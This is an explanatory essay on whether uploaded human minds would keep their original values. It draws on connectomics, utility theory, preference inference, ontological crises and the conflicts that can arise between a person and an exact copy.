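# Would the first uploaded humans keep their values?

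## What would it mean to turn a person into software?

Mind uploading is the hypothetical conversion of a human mind into a computer program. If the conversion worked, the program would have the person's memories and would reason and talk as the person did, either in a robot body or in a simulated world. An *upload* is a human mind running as software, whatever method produced it, and the *original* is the biological person it came from. Nobody has uploaded a human being, so the evidence about the first uploads is indirect. It consists of experiments on small animals and language models, some formal results, a lot of philosophical argument, and some speculation.

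Suppose a laboratory scans the brain of a woman devoted to her daughter and to medical research, then builds a program from the scan. The program knows her daughter's name and her unfinished papers, but it may not care about them as much as she did or in the same order. A mind's *values* are what it cares about and acts on, and whether the program shares the woman's values depends partly on how the laboratory made it.

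### Three routes

A *whole brain emulation* is an upload made by scanning a brain and simulating its parts closely enough to reproduce how it works. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) reports that many people expect some version of this method to become feasible first. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the following stages. Researchers record the activity of as many single neurons as they can while the animal is alive. After its death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, or points of contact. Modellers then write equations for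 the neurons, adjust the unknown values until the model's activity matches the recordings, and connect the model to a real or virtual body.

Such a scan captures the shapes of the cells and the contacts between them, but very little of the chemistry that determines how strongly one neuron drives another, such as the types of receptor at each synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues also list hormones, signalling peptides, the non-neuronal cells known as glia and the rules by which synapses change with experience. They consider it an open empirical question which of these a faithful emulation needs. Some of the chemicals they list affect mood, appetite and attachment. An emulation without them might recall every fact of a person's life and still want different things, though this is an inference that no experiment has tested.

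Gradual replacement would leave the person awake. In the version Chalmers describes, tiny devices enter the brain and each attaches to one neuron. The device learns to predict how the neuron responds to its inputs, and when the predictions are good enough it replaces the neuron, perhaps sending the computation by radio to an outside computer. The devices move from neuron to neuron until no biological ones remain. This would copy each cell's working behaviour directly, including effects of chemistry that a scan of dead tissue misses. It would leave out any behaviour that didn't occur while the device was observing, such as how the neuron responds to a rare hormonal state or how it would have changed over ten more years of learning. The method is still a thought experiment, since no such device exists.

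A *record-based copy* is a model trained on a person's letters, messages, recordings and past choices to continue them as the person would, without copying the brain's structure. Chalmers imagines a much stronger form, in which a superintelligent AI uses writings, video, genetic material and brain scans to reconstruct something close to the original's functional organisation. A model trained on the records alone learns patterns in what the person said and did. It lacks whatever the person never wrote down or acted on, as well as the brain processes that produced their words and actions.

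Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an *emulation* if it produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail, and a *simulation* if it only matches the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asks about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The same reasoning applies to values. A diary may record that its author gave up a promotion to look after a sick parent, but not what she would do if the parent asked her not to. Copying from records is the only route that developers can already try on people, so experiments on such copies can test how far this argument holds in practice.

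### The state of the science in late 2026

The largest brain anyone has fully mapped, synapse by synapse, is the fruit fly's. A 2024 map of an adult female's brain contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Two maps released in 2026 also include the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes one, released in June by a team led by Harvard and Princeton laboratories. The other, of a male, has 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports 124 million synaptic connections in the male map.

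The September map's comparison of male and female brains is relevant to values because it suggests that two brains can share about 95 percent of their cells and still belong to animals that pursue different things. Just under 5 percent of the neurons in the male brain are unique to males or differ from their female counterparts. These neurons are mostly in regions that control decisions and behaviour, and the researchers think they may be enough to make one animal court and the other lay eggs.

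A connectome can't be run as a model until someone adds rules for how its neurons behave. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues did this for the female map by having every neuron accumulate input, leak some of it away, fire at a threshold and reset. They took the connections and the number of synapses in each from the map, and used machine-learning predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to set whether its connections excite or inhibit. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, which a real fly extends when it touches something sweet. They then used light to activate the corresponding cells in living flies. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука reports in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) that some predictions held and others failed.

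In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a brain model of this kind to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The virtual fly walks, grooms itself, turns towards a smell and feeds. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model rests on the 2024 work and that Eon had not released the link to the body, which was the new part. A wave of amateur demonstrations followed the September map, including one in which a fly seems to play the video game Beat Saber. Its creator acknowledged that the system had overlearned one track and failed on others. Mineault (2026) reviewed the methods in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

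Mineault also notes that wiring varies little between flies and largely determines what a circuit does, whereas in the mammalian cortex much of a circuit's function depends on learning. People's loyalties and convictions are mostly learned and vary from person to person, so even a perfect fly emulation would be weak evidence that the same method could reproduce them.

A human brain is also much larger than a fly's. The volumes below come from *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), and the mouse and human neuron counts come from Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by an advocate of brain emulation.

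| Brain | Volume (mm³) | Neurons | Largest synapse-level map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 0.0175 | about 139,000 | Whole brain |
| Mouse | about 500 | about 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex |
| Human | about 1,200,000 | about 86 billion | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex |

Science Media Centre Spain's *Published a detailed map of the connections between brain cells in mice* (2025) reports that the mouse sample contains 524 million synapses and more than 200,000 cells, of which about 84,000 are neurons. (Zanichelli and colleagues give 120,000 neurons, a number that appears to include glia.) The researchers recorded the activity of 75,000 of the neurons before cutting the tissue, according to the project's own page, MICrONS Explorer's *cortical mm3*. The sample is valuable because it is very rare to have both activity recordings and a map of the connections for the same tissue. In the human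 sample, people had fully proofread 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping the whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading, according to Asimov Press. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years with the tools of the time. Developers expect the cost to fall sharply. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) forecast a hundredfold drop within five years. He also announced a method from the non-profit E11 Bio in which each neuron makes its own combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode and helps software tell neighbouring cells apart. The advocate writing for Asimov Press thinks a mouse map could be made in about five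 years for $100 million.

These are forecasts by people who build or promote the tools. If the $100 million forecast proved right and cost rose in proportion to volume, a human map would cost about $240 billion, although unit prices would presumably fall along the way. Using the barcodes in humans would also require genetically altering a living person's neurons before the scan, because cells have to be alive to make the proteins.

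All this money would buy a map of the brain's structure, and inferring function from structure remains an unsolved problem. Researchers can hope to fill the gap in a fly by recording and stimulating neurons across its brain, but they can't do this in a human. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording of mammalian brains to stay limited for the foreseeable future. A 2024 simulation from Fudan University in China had as many neurons as a human brain but captured very little of any particular person. It ran 86 billion model neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of biological time. Its wiring was an educated guess based on an MRI scan of one of the researchers, and each neuron had on average 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain.

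Sceptics mainly point to this gap. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT and Harvard who works on emulation, cites the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have long had the complete wiring of its 302 neurons, but nobody has emulated its brain activity. He concludes that wiring alone is not enough and also wants chemical data and recordings of the behaving animal. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist at MIT, finds it hard to imagine how anyone could upload a mind with current knowledge, though he adds "never say never". His colleague Ila Fiete thinks the transfer could be possible and cites early models that infer the function of individual neurons from fly wiring. She thinks it would be difficult to extend this to a whole brain, since nobody understands most of its circuits.

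The timetables therefore differ. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, while researchers cited by the McGovern Institute estimate that mapping the mouse brain alone will take 10 to 15. The advocate at Asimov Press thinks an emulated human brain is likely within a few decades. The worm's nervous system was mapped years ago but still hasn't been emulated, which is a reason to doubt any date based on mapping speed.

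### Consciousness, identity and values

Whether an upload is conscious, whether it is the same person as the original, and whether it has the same values are separate questions.

Chalmers contrasts biological theories of consciousness, which hold that no program can have experiences, with functionalist theories, which hold that anything with the right causal organisation is conscious. He argues for functionalism by imagining that a person's neurons are gradually replaced with artificial parts that do exactly what the neurons did. The person would behave the same at every stage, but their experience could vanish when one tiny component is swapped, fade while they insist that nothing has changed, or stay. Chalmers favours the third outcome because he finds the first two hard to believe. This is an argument from plausibility, and he grants that nobody has an instrument for detecting consciousness.

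Whether an upload keeps a person's values is a separate question from whether it is the same person. A molecule-for-molecule twin would share all of someone's traits, including their values, but killing the original would still end that person's life, even if the twin survived. Conversely, a man who loses his faith at forty has different values, but the law and his family still consider him the same man.

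An upload could also keep a person's values without being conscious. If the biological theories of consciousness are right, it might feel nothing and still make every choice the original would have made. Some people will object that a thing without feelings cares about nothing. They can read "values" here as meaning only the pattern of choices, which is also the part that matters to anyone who has to live alongside the upload.

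### What there is to preserve

A *terminal* value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental* value is something they want as a means. The test is whether they would still want it if it led to nothing else. The woman in the example wants a salary because it pays for her daughter's schooling, but she wants her daughter to flourish for its own sake. People want many things, such as health, for both reasons. An upload might lose all interest in food and rent and start to worry about the price of computing time without any change in its terminal values, because it would need different means to the same ends. Behaviour alone can therefore suggest a change in terminal values where there was none, or hide a real one.

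Some values are *indexical*, meaning they refer to whoever holds them, like "that I survive" or "that my child is safe". A perfect copy of a person's wish to survive, in a new mind, is about that mind's survival instead of the original person's. A copied wish for malaria to end is still about the same thing.

*Value drift* is change in a mind's terminal values over time, whether or not the mind approves of it. A copying error, by contrast, is present from the moment the upload starts to run. Biological people's values drift too, so the fair comparison for an upload after ten years is with the person its original would have become in that time. Nobody can observe that person if the scan destroyed the brain.

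Values are also distinct from the brain's *reward signal*. On the standard account in neuroscience, this signal is a mechanism of learning in which certain cells release more dopamine when an outcome is better than expected, and this strengthens the behaviour that led to it. A smoker's brain rewards each cigarette even while the smoker sincerely wants to stop, and few parents would accept their child's misery in exchange for a device that held the signal at its maximum. An emulation with perfect reward circuits would have the mechanism that helped to form the person's values and would continue to shape them. But it would have the values themselves only if the scan had also captured the changes that decades of learning had made in the brain.

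The most exact way to write down what an agent wants is a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number such that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the expected utility is

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*),

where p(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, u(*o*) is the outcome's utility, and the sum runs over all the outcomes.

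Suppose the woman can keep a job near her daughter or take a research post abroad. Staying guarantees her a life near her daughter, which she gives a utility of 60. She thinks going abroad is equally likely to lead to a major discovery, worth 100 to her, or to nothing much, worth 10. Going has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, so she stays. Her upload has the same memories and judges the odds the same way, but it gives life near the daughter a utility of only 50, so it takes the post. An examiner who asked the upload about her past and the two jobs' prospects would have found no fault in the copy.

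The numbers are meaningful only in comparison with one another. Doubling them all, or adding five to each, changes no decision, and a utility of 60 is not an amount of happiness. The formula also assumes that a person's preferences are consistent enough for a single set of numbers to fit every choice they would make. If human preferences are less consistent than that, a person still has values that an upload could keep or lose, but no one could check the upload by comparing its utilities with the person's.

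## Do people have a utility function that could be carried over?

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make in a way no utility function can reproduce. A person chooses between options A and B for a draw from 100 numbered tickets, then between C and D for a separate draw. The tickets pay as follows.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
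|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them millionaires for certain. They then choose D, because a 10 percent chance of $5 million looks better than an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B requires

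u(1) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1),

and subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(1) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(5). Preferring D to C requires

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1), which is the exact opposite. No three numbers can satisfy both. The table shows why. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they should make no difference to either comparison. Without that column the two choices are identical.

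The contradiction follows from arithmetic, but the evidence on how people respond to it is mixed. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about which answers were rational. Some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers.

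An economist can reconcile these choices with a utility function by describing the outcomes more finely. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million is arguably worse than winning nothing on a long shot, and if it is given a lower utility, choosing both A and D is consistent. For some people that may be the right description. But a theorist who can split outcomes whenever a choice doesn't fit will find a utility function for any behaviour, and that function won't help predict the next choice.

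A faithful upload of someone who picks A and D would also pick A and D. If it picked A and C, its preferences would be more consistent than the original's, which would be a reason to suspect a copying error. At first, an upload would inherit the mechanism that produces the original's choices, including its responses to things that have nothing to do with outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. They also cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values.

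### Why behaviour leaves the preferences open

People may have a utility function that their mistakes obscure. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observing what a person does isn't enough to separate the mistakes from the utility function.

They describe a person as a *reward function* paired with a *planner*. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, so it represents what the person wants (it is not the brain's dopamine signal). The planner turns those wants into actions, and contains all the person's rationality, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose the woman with a daughter and a research career spends her evenings at the laboratory in weeks with a deadline and at home in quiet weeks. At least three pairs produce this behaviour. In each, the option she wants has a reward of 1 and the other has 0.

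| Reading | What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| Committed researcher | The laboratory in deadline weeks, home in quiet weeks | She does what she wants most |
| Pressured parent | Home every evening | Deadlines override what she wants |
| Reversed | Home in deadline weeks, the laboratory in quiet weeks | She does what she wants least |

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises the example by showing that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed behaviour. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer would not help. Guessing the reward function is also risky, because whatever policy a helper follows, some reward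 function remains possible under which that policy does at least half as badly as the worst mistake available. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

The reversed reading seems absurd, but looking for the simplest explanation doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. Reversing the reading adds almost no length to a program for the committed researcher, because it only requires a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner, and the two cancel. Some empty explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and just acts as she does, are among the simplest of all. The result holds for programming languages that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments,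 that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complicated than the empty ones.

People nevertheless judge one another's wants and weaknesses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, which they could not have learned from observation alone. Asking a person what they want doesn't settle the matter either, because the answer changes with how an interviewer phrases the question.

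As long as the upload runs on the original's planner, both readings predict the same acts, so nobody has to choose between them. The developers do have to choose if they want to improve the planner. Suppose they offer to cure the woman's upload of its weakness for deadlines. If she was a pressured parent, the cured upload goes home every evening and has more of what she always wanted. But if she was a committed researcher, she had no such weakness, and the "cure" removes part of her devotion to research.

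A brain scan provides evidence beyond behaviour, which the theorem does not cover. If the scan showed one circuit that represented an evening with her daughter as attractive and another that suppressed it when a deadline approached, it would be more natural to read her as the pressured parent. Someone would still have to decide that the first circuit held a value and the second was a fault, though the second might equally be her sense of duty. The makers of a copy based on records would not have the evidence from a scan.

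### Would an upload be pushed into having one?

A well-known argument holds that any agent without a utility function has a reason to acquire one, because a clever trader could otherwise lead it into a sure loss. The standard example is the *money pump*, and ordinary habits of thought can make people vulnerable to it.

Suppose the woman's upload has a robot body and is choosing a city to live in. Lisbon is nearest to her daughter, then Oslo, then Kyoto. Oslo has the best laboratory, followed by Kyoto and then Lisbon. Most of her friends live in Kyoto, fewer in Lisbon and fewest in Oslo. Between any two cities, the upload prefers the one that ranks higher on at least two of these three counts. It therefore prefers Lisbon to Oslo, Oslo to Kyoto and Kyoto to Lisbon. It starts in Lisbon with $1,000, and an agent offers to arrange each move for $100. The upload pays to move to Kyoto, then to Oslo,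 then to Lisbon. It is now back in Lisbon with $700, and it would accept the first offer again.

A similar trick works on the Allais pattern. Someone gives the upload option C, then charges it $100 to switch to D, which it prefers. They draw a ticket but reveal only whether its number is above 11. If it is, both options pay nothing and the upload has lost $100. If it isn't, D offers ten chances in eleven of $5 million, while C offers a certain $1 million. An upload that prefers certainty pays another $100 to switch back. Whichever ticket is drawn, the upload ends up poorer than if it had kept C.

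Both tricks depend on an agent that considers each offer in isolation. An upload that remembered the first trip round the three cities could refuse the second, and one that foresaw its later change of mind could refuse to pay for D. People have inconsistent preferences, but most don't go bankrupt because of them. Uploads might be easier to exploit, since anyone who stole a copy could try thousands of sequences of offers on it until one worked, then make the same offers to the original upload. This is speculative, but it requires no technology beyond the ability to copy uploads.

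The mathematics behind the argument is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. An agent's preferences among gambles fit a utility function if they meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: the preferences contain no cycles such as the one among the cities.
- *Continuity*: no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it can never be outweighed.
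- *Independence*: a part that two gambles have in common makes no difference to the choice between them. The Allais pattern breaks this condition.

Results of this type are often called *coherence theorems*. The theorem applies to an agent that already meets the four conditions, so whether an upload should meet them is a separate question. Completeness is the hardest condition to defend.

Suppose the upload can't decide between a year near the daughter and a year at a research post abroad. If it were exactly indifferent, an extra $100 would make it choose the year near the daughter. Many people would still be undecided after such an offer, which suggests that they have a gap in their preferences rather than a tie. A trader might try to exploit the gap. If the upload starts with the year near the daughter plus $100, it has no objection to swapping that for the research year, and then swapping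 the research year for the year near the daughter without the $100. It has then lost $100 through two swaps, neither of which went against its preferences. But the upload can protect itself by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up. It then refuses the second swap and loses nothing, even though its preferences still have the gap.

A defender of the money-pump argument can reply that the rule supplies the missing preference in practice. Once the upload has given up the year near the daughter plus $100, it behaves as if it preferred the research year to the plain year near the daughter, and an observer could fit a utility function to its later choices. That is true, but the function would depend on which offer came first, so the observer would learn little from it about what the original person cared about.

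Eckersley raises a related objection in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. He argues that utility functions are problematic when an agent has several independent objectives that it can't reduce to one another. Love for a child and devotion to research may well be such objectives.

So an upload has a reason to avoid sure losses, but it can do that without a complete utility function. If it does want one, the coherence arguments don't determine which it should adopt. The upload could break its cycle by giving up any one of its three preferences. Giving up Kyoto over Lisbon would put Lisbon at the top of its list, giving up Lisbon over Oslo would put Oslo there, and giving up Oslo over Kyoto would put Kyoto there. Two copies of the same woman could therefore each become perfectly consistent and live on different continents. Each would then have a reason to protect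 the function it had chosen, so an arbitrary early choice could last.

### What old wishes would refer to

A utility function can only rank outcomes that the agent can describe. An agent's *ontology* is the set of basic things and states it uses to describe the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) uses the term *ontological crisis* for what happens when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. In the paper's example, a machine aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new description of the world may not mention them.

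De Blanc's remedy is to look for the closest match between the states of the old model and those of the new one. He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and discovers that there are five. A program searched for the mapping that best allowed each model to predict the other's behaviour. In the best of ten runs, it matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It assigned the new middle position to the old second and third, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496.

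The agent's goal survives the translation because it was about an end of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third position, the new function would give a utility of 1 to the fourth position and about 0.5 to the middle one. That is a reasonable answer, but the original goal doesn't determine it. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

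In *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012), the computer engineer Wei Dai applies the idea to people. He imagines a robot that collects loose change around the house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function is written for coins, so the program crashes when its input is particles. Wei Dai thinks people's values also depend on a rough picture of the world, made up of oneself, other people and mere matter, in which pain is something like a label attached to a person. People who learn physics keep this picture rather than rebuilding their values from particles, and use physics for the few problems where it helps. He calls this clever, but doubts that it would work in a world where people had huge numbers of copies or merged into group minds with no clear boundaries.

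An upload would wake up in a different world from the one in which its wishes formed. It might, for example, want to go on eating good food. For the original person, eating provided tastes, energy and an evening with friends all at once. For the upload, the tastes may come from a program and the energy from a power station, and the friends may be eating something else. The phrase "my body" would also be ambiguous, since it could mean the simulated body, a robot, the computers that run the program or the remains of the original.

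"Dying" is harder, because more depends on it. It might mean that the program stops running, that someone deletes this copy, or that the last copy and the last backup are gone. An upload that took the first meaning would dread every pause for maintenance, while one that took the last might agree to be deleted at the end of a working day if another copy carried on. Whose survival the wish is about is a separate problem that copying also raises. While the woman was biological, these events would have happened together, so she never had to choose between them.

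AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview with the co-author of the theorem about planners and rewards, uses mass as an example of a concept that has to be extended when someone learns special relativity. Physicists found two candidates for its meaning, one that is the same for every observer and one that increases with speed. The two agree at everyday speeds, so earlier experience with scales could not have shown which of them "mass" had meant. Physicists could choose the more convenient one, but an upload deciding what counts as its death has more at stake.

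One reader of Wei Dai's essay objected that there is no real crisis, because a person's brain already turns the world into a picture and the picture into a judgement, and these steps produce a judgement whatever the world consists of. This is a good reply to the comparison with the robot, since an emulated brain would not crash when it learned that someone had deleted one of its copies. It would feel grief, relief or nothing much, and act accordingly. But its reaction might depend on how the news arrived, just as the prices people will pay depend on irrelevant digits. The upload might also notice this and want to revise its reaction, but the old mechanism provides no agreed way to do so.

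Loss of religious faith is the nearest precedent. Wei Dai considers it a mild case, if it is one at all, because a world without God still contains oneself, other people and matter. Another reader disagreed, imagining a believer who put avoiding God's displeasure above everything else. Such a person would have used their other concerns only to break ties, and after losing their faith would have nothing else left to guide them. Few believers seem to rank their concerns so strictly, and many former believers keep most of their old attachments. That is mildly reassuring about uploads, although they may have to work out what counts as one person, which no believer has had to do.

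### Choosing a function by reflection

If an upload had to choose a utility function, it might do best to think about it for a long time first. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good the person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for this approach of specifying a procedure for working out values without stating them.

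In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to make the procedure exact, so that it could be given to a powerful AI as a goal. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the proposal starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and specifies an environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The utility function is whatever the brain comes up with at the end. The definition is precise even if nobody runs the simulation, just as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ is definite even though no one could count them. The AI would have to estimate the utility function as best it could.

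Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. Uploads make the thought experiment more literal, because the upload is the model of the brain and could actually do some of the thinking. The upload would also face difficulties that a thought experiment can ignore. A person thinking alone for three hundred years might become wise, bored, or mad, and the result would count under the definition in each case.

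Two copies of one person would have to arrive at the same utility function if they started in exactly the same state, received exactly the same inputs and ran on hardware that introduced no randomness, because they would be the same computation run twice. Their agreement would not show that the function was right for that person. If one copy spent the first week reading Kant and the other spent it grieving for a friend, the definition would apply to each copy separately and would not guarantee that their functions matched.

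Whether such differences would disappear depends on whether there are facts about how to turn emotions and intuitions into consistent preferences. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai sets out six philosophical possibilities, none supported by experiment, and says he is uncertain which is true. The last column below shows what each would imply for two copies whose experiences had begun to differ.

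| Position | Would two copies settle on the same function? |
|---|---|
| There are facts about what preferences to have, and most advanced minds discover and share them | Yes, if both discovered the facts, and most other advanced minds would agree with them |
| There are facts about what everyone should value, but they control only part of each mind | On the moral part, yes. Each copy could strike a different compromise with its other wants |
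| There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and intuitions into preferences | Yes, if they still had the same emotions and intuitions and both applied the rules correctly |
| There are no rules of that kind either, but each person's reflection converges on one result | Yes, provided that their separate experiences had not made them different people in the relevant respects |
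| Reflection diverges, depending on small differences at the start or on the order of the arguments | Often not |
| There are no normative facts at all, even about what is rational | There is no reason to expect it, and they might not even agree on how to make decisions |

A reader asked Wei Dai what separates the third and fourth positions, which look alike. The answer in the discussion was that they differ on whether there are rules for turning intuitions into preferences. If there are, a person can reflect until their views are completely stable and still get it wrong, so two copies could agree with each other and both be mistaken. If there are no such rules, stability is the only standard, and a copy could be mistaken only if it had not finished thinking.

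In Wei Dai's example of divergence, if reflection is very sensitive to its starting point, whether a person had a cup of coffee before they began could change what they valued at the end. The experiments on question order and on the Allais choices show that people's judgements do shift for reasons as slight as this. But the experiments are only weak evidence for divergence, because the participants thought for minutes rather than years, and longer reflection might correct for small differences in how it began.

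Uploads could be used to test whether a person would reach the same values if she met the same arguments in a different order, which is impossible with biological people because nobody can live the same decade twice. Someone could start two copies from the same saved state, give them the same books in opposite orders and compare what they wanted after a simulated century. If the copies still disagreed, that would count against the idea that a person's reflection leads to one set of values, though a defender could argue that they needed more time. If they agreed, her utility function would at least not depend on the reading order, but the test could not show whether the original person, who had never had a century to think, would have recognised it as her own.

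## If the copy were exact, whose values would it have?

Suppose the laboratory makes no mistakes, and the upload responds to every input as the woman's own brain would have. One can argue that it must then start with her values. How a person's brain works at a given moment determines what they value then, because it determines what they notice, choose and later regret. An exact copy works the same way, so the upload starts out caring about whatever the woman cared about when the laboratory scanned her.

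The argument doesn't require the upload to be conscious, to be the same person as the woman or to have a utility function. Strokes, dementia and drugs can all change what a person cares about, which is evidence that values depend at least in part on the brain. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, adopt the conclusion as a working assumption. In their account, an upload begins with the original's memories, personality traits and "internal value system", and its own experiences shape it from then on. They also admit that nobody knows how much of the self a structural replica would capture.

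The argument fails if something besides the brain's workings helps determine a person's values. A soul would be one such thing, and many people believe in souls. A person's history might be another. The woman is faithful to her husband partly because she once made him a promise. The upload remembers making the promise but never made it. Someone who thinks fidelity means keeping one's own word could say that the upload has her feelings about the promise but no promise to keep. Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to a copy that is exact in every respect that matters to values, and only at the moment the upload starts.

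An exact copy would also keep the person's opinion of uploading, which makes it hard to find out whether the procedure worked by asking the upload. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work on biostasis, the long-term preservation of human bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them. One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would still be enthusiastic. Someone with philosophical doubts would be unhappy to learn that they were running on a computer, unless they had accepted the idea beforehand. The two uploads might be equally good copies, so neither one's opinion would show whether a person had survived.

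### One savings account and one marriage

Now suppose the scan leaves the woman unharmed. She goes home to her husband, her daughter and $80,000 in savings. The upload wakes in a robot body, remembers putting that money aside for twenty years, and is exactly as determined as she is to keep it. Until someone tells it that it is the upload, it has no reason to expect a dispute over the money.

An indexical value refers to whoever holds it, as in "I want to control the savings". A perfect scan gives the upload the same value as the woman, but the upload's "I" refers to the upload. They can't both have all the money, so their goals conflict even though their dispositions are identical. This isn't a copying error, because if the woman guards her savings closely, an upload that cheerfully gave them up would be a worse copy of her.

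How much the two would quarrel depends on what she wants.

| Her wish before the scan | What the two want afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| That malaria ends | The same outcome | They agree |
| That my daughter is safe | The safety of the same girl | They agree about her safety, but may both want to raise her |
| That I control my savings | Each wants the account | They compete, though they could divide the money |
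| That I stay married to my husband | Each wants to be his wife | They compete for something that is hard to divide |
| That I survive | Each wants its own survival | They compete only if there isn't enough to keep both going |

If she wanted the savings only to pay for her daughter's schooling, the third row would be no problem, because both of them would spend the money the same way. The marriage is harder because her husband also has an indexical value, to stay married to "my wife", and he has to decide who that is. He may choose one of them, both or neither, and the accuracy of the scan doesn't settle the choice.

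In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, the AI alignment researcher Cole Wyeth uses *re-centring* to mean moving indexical values from an original to its upload. For example, he wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and wouldn't be content if someone else solved them. For his upload to fulfil that wish, "I" has to come to mean the upload. Wyeth warns that re-centring can fail when a person's values are highly indexical.

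The upload will probably re-centre without any effort, since in any mind the word "my" refers to whoever is using it. Whether the woman would accept the result depends on what she wanted. If she wanted a life of research to continue from the one she has led, the upload's career gives her that. If she wanted this particular woman to go on living, the upload could do research for centuries without fulfilling her wish. It would be satisfied and she would not, although both had the same values in the sense that the argument from exact copying guarantees.

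If the scan destroyed the brain, the upload would have no rival, but the gap in the rule would remain. Only the heirs might contest the upload's claim to the savings, and the upload would say, "I survived." But whether the woman's wish to survive had come true would depend on whether she had counted the upload as herself.

### Would an upload look after its original?

Wyeth thinks such conflicts would usually be mild. He is interested in uploads because he wants to know whether any agent can be *aligned* with a less intelligent one, meaning that it reliably pursues what the other wants. A person and a faster copy of that person seem to him the clearest example, and he suspects they are essentially the only one.

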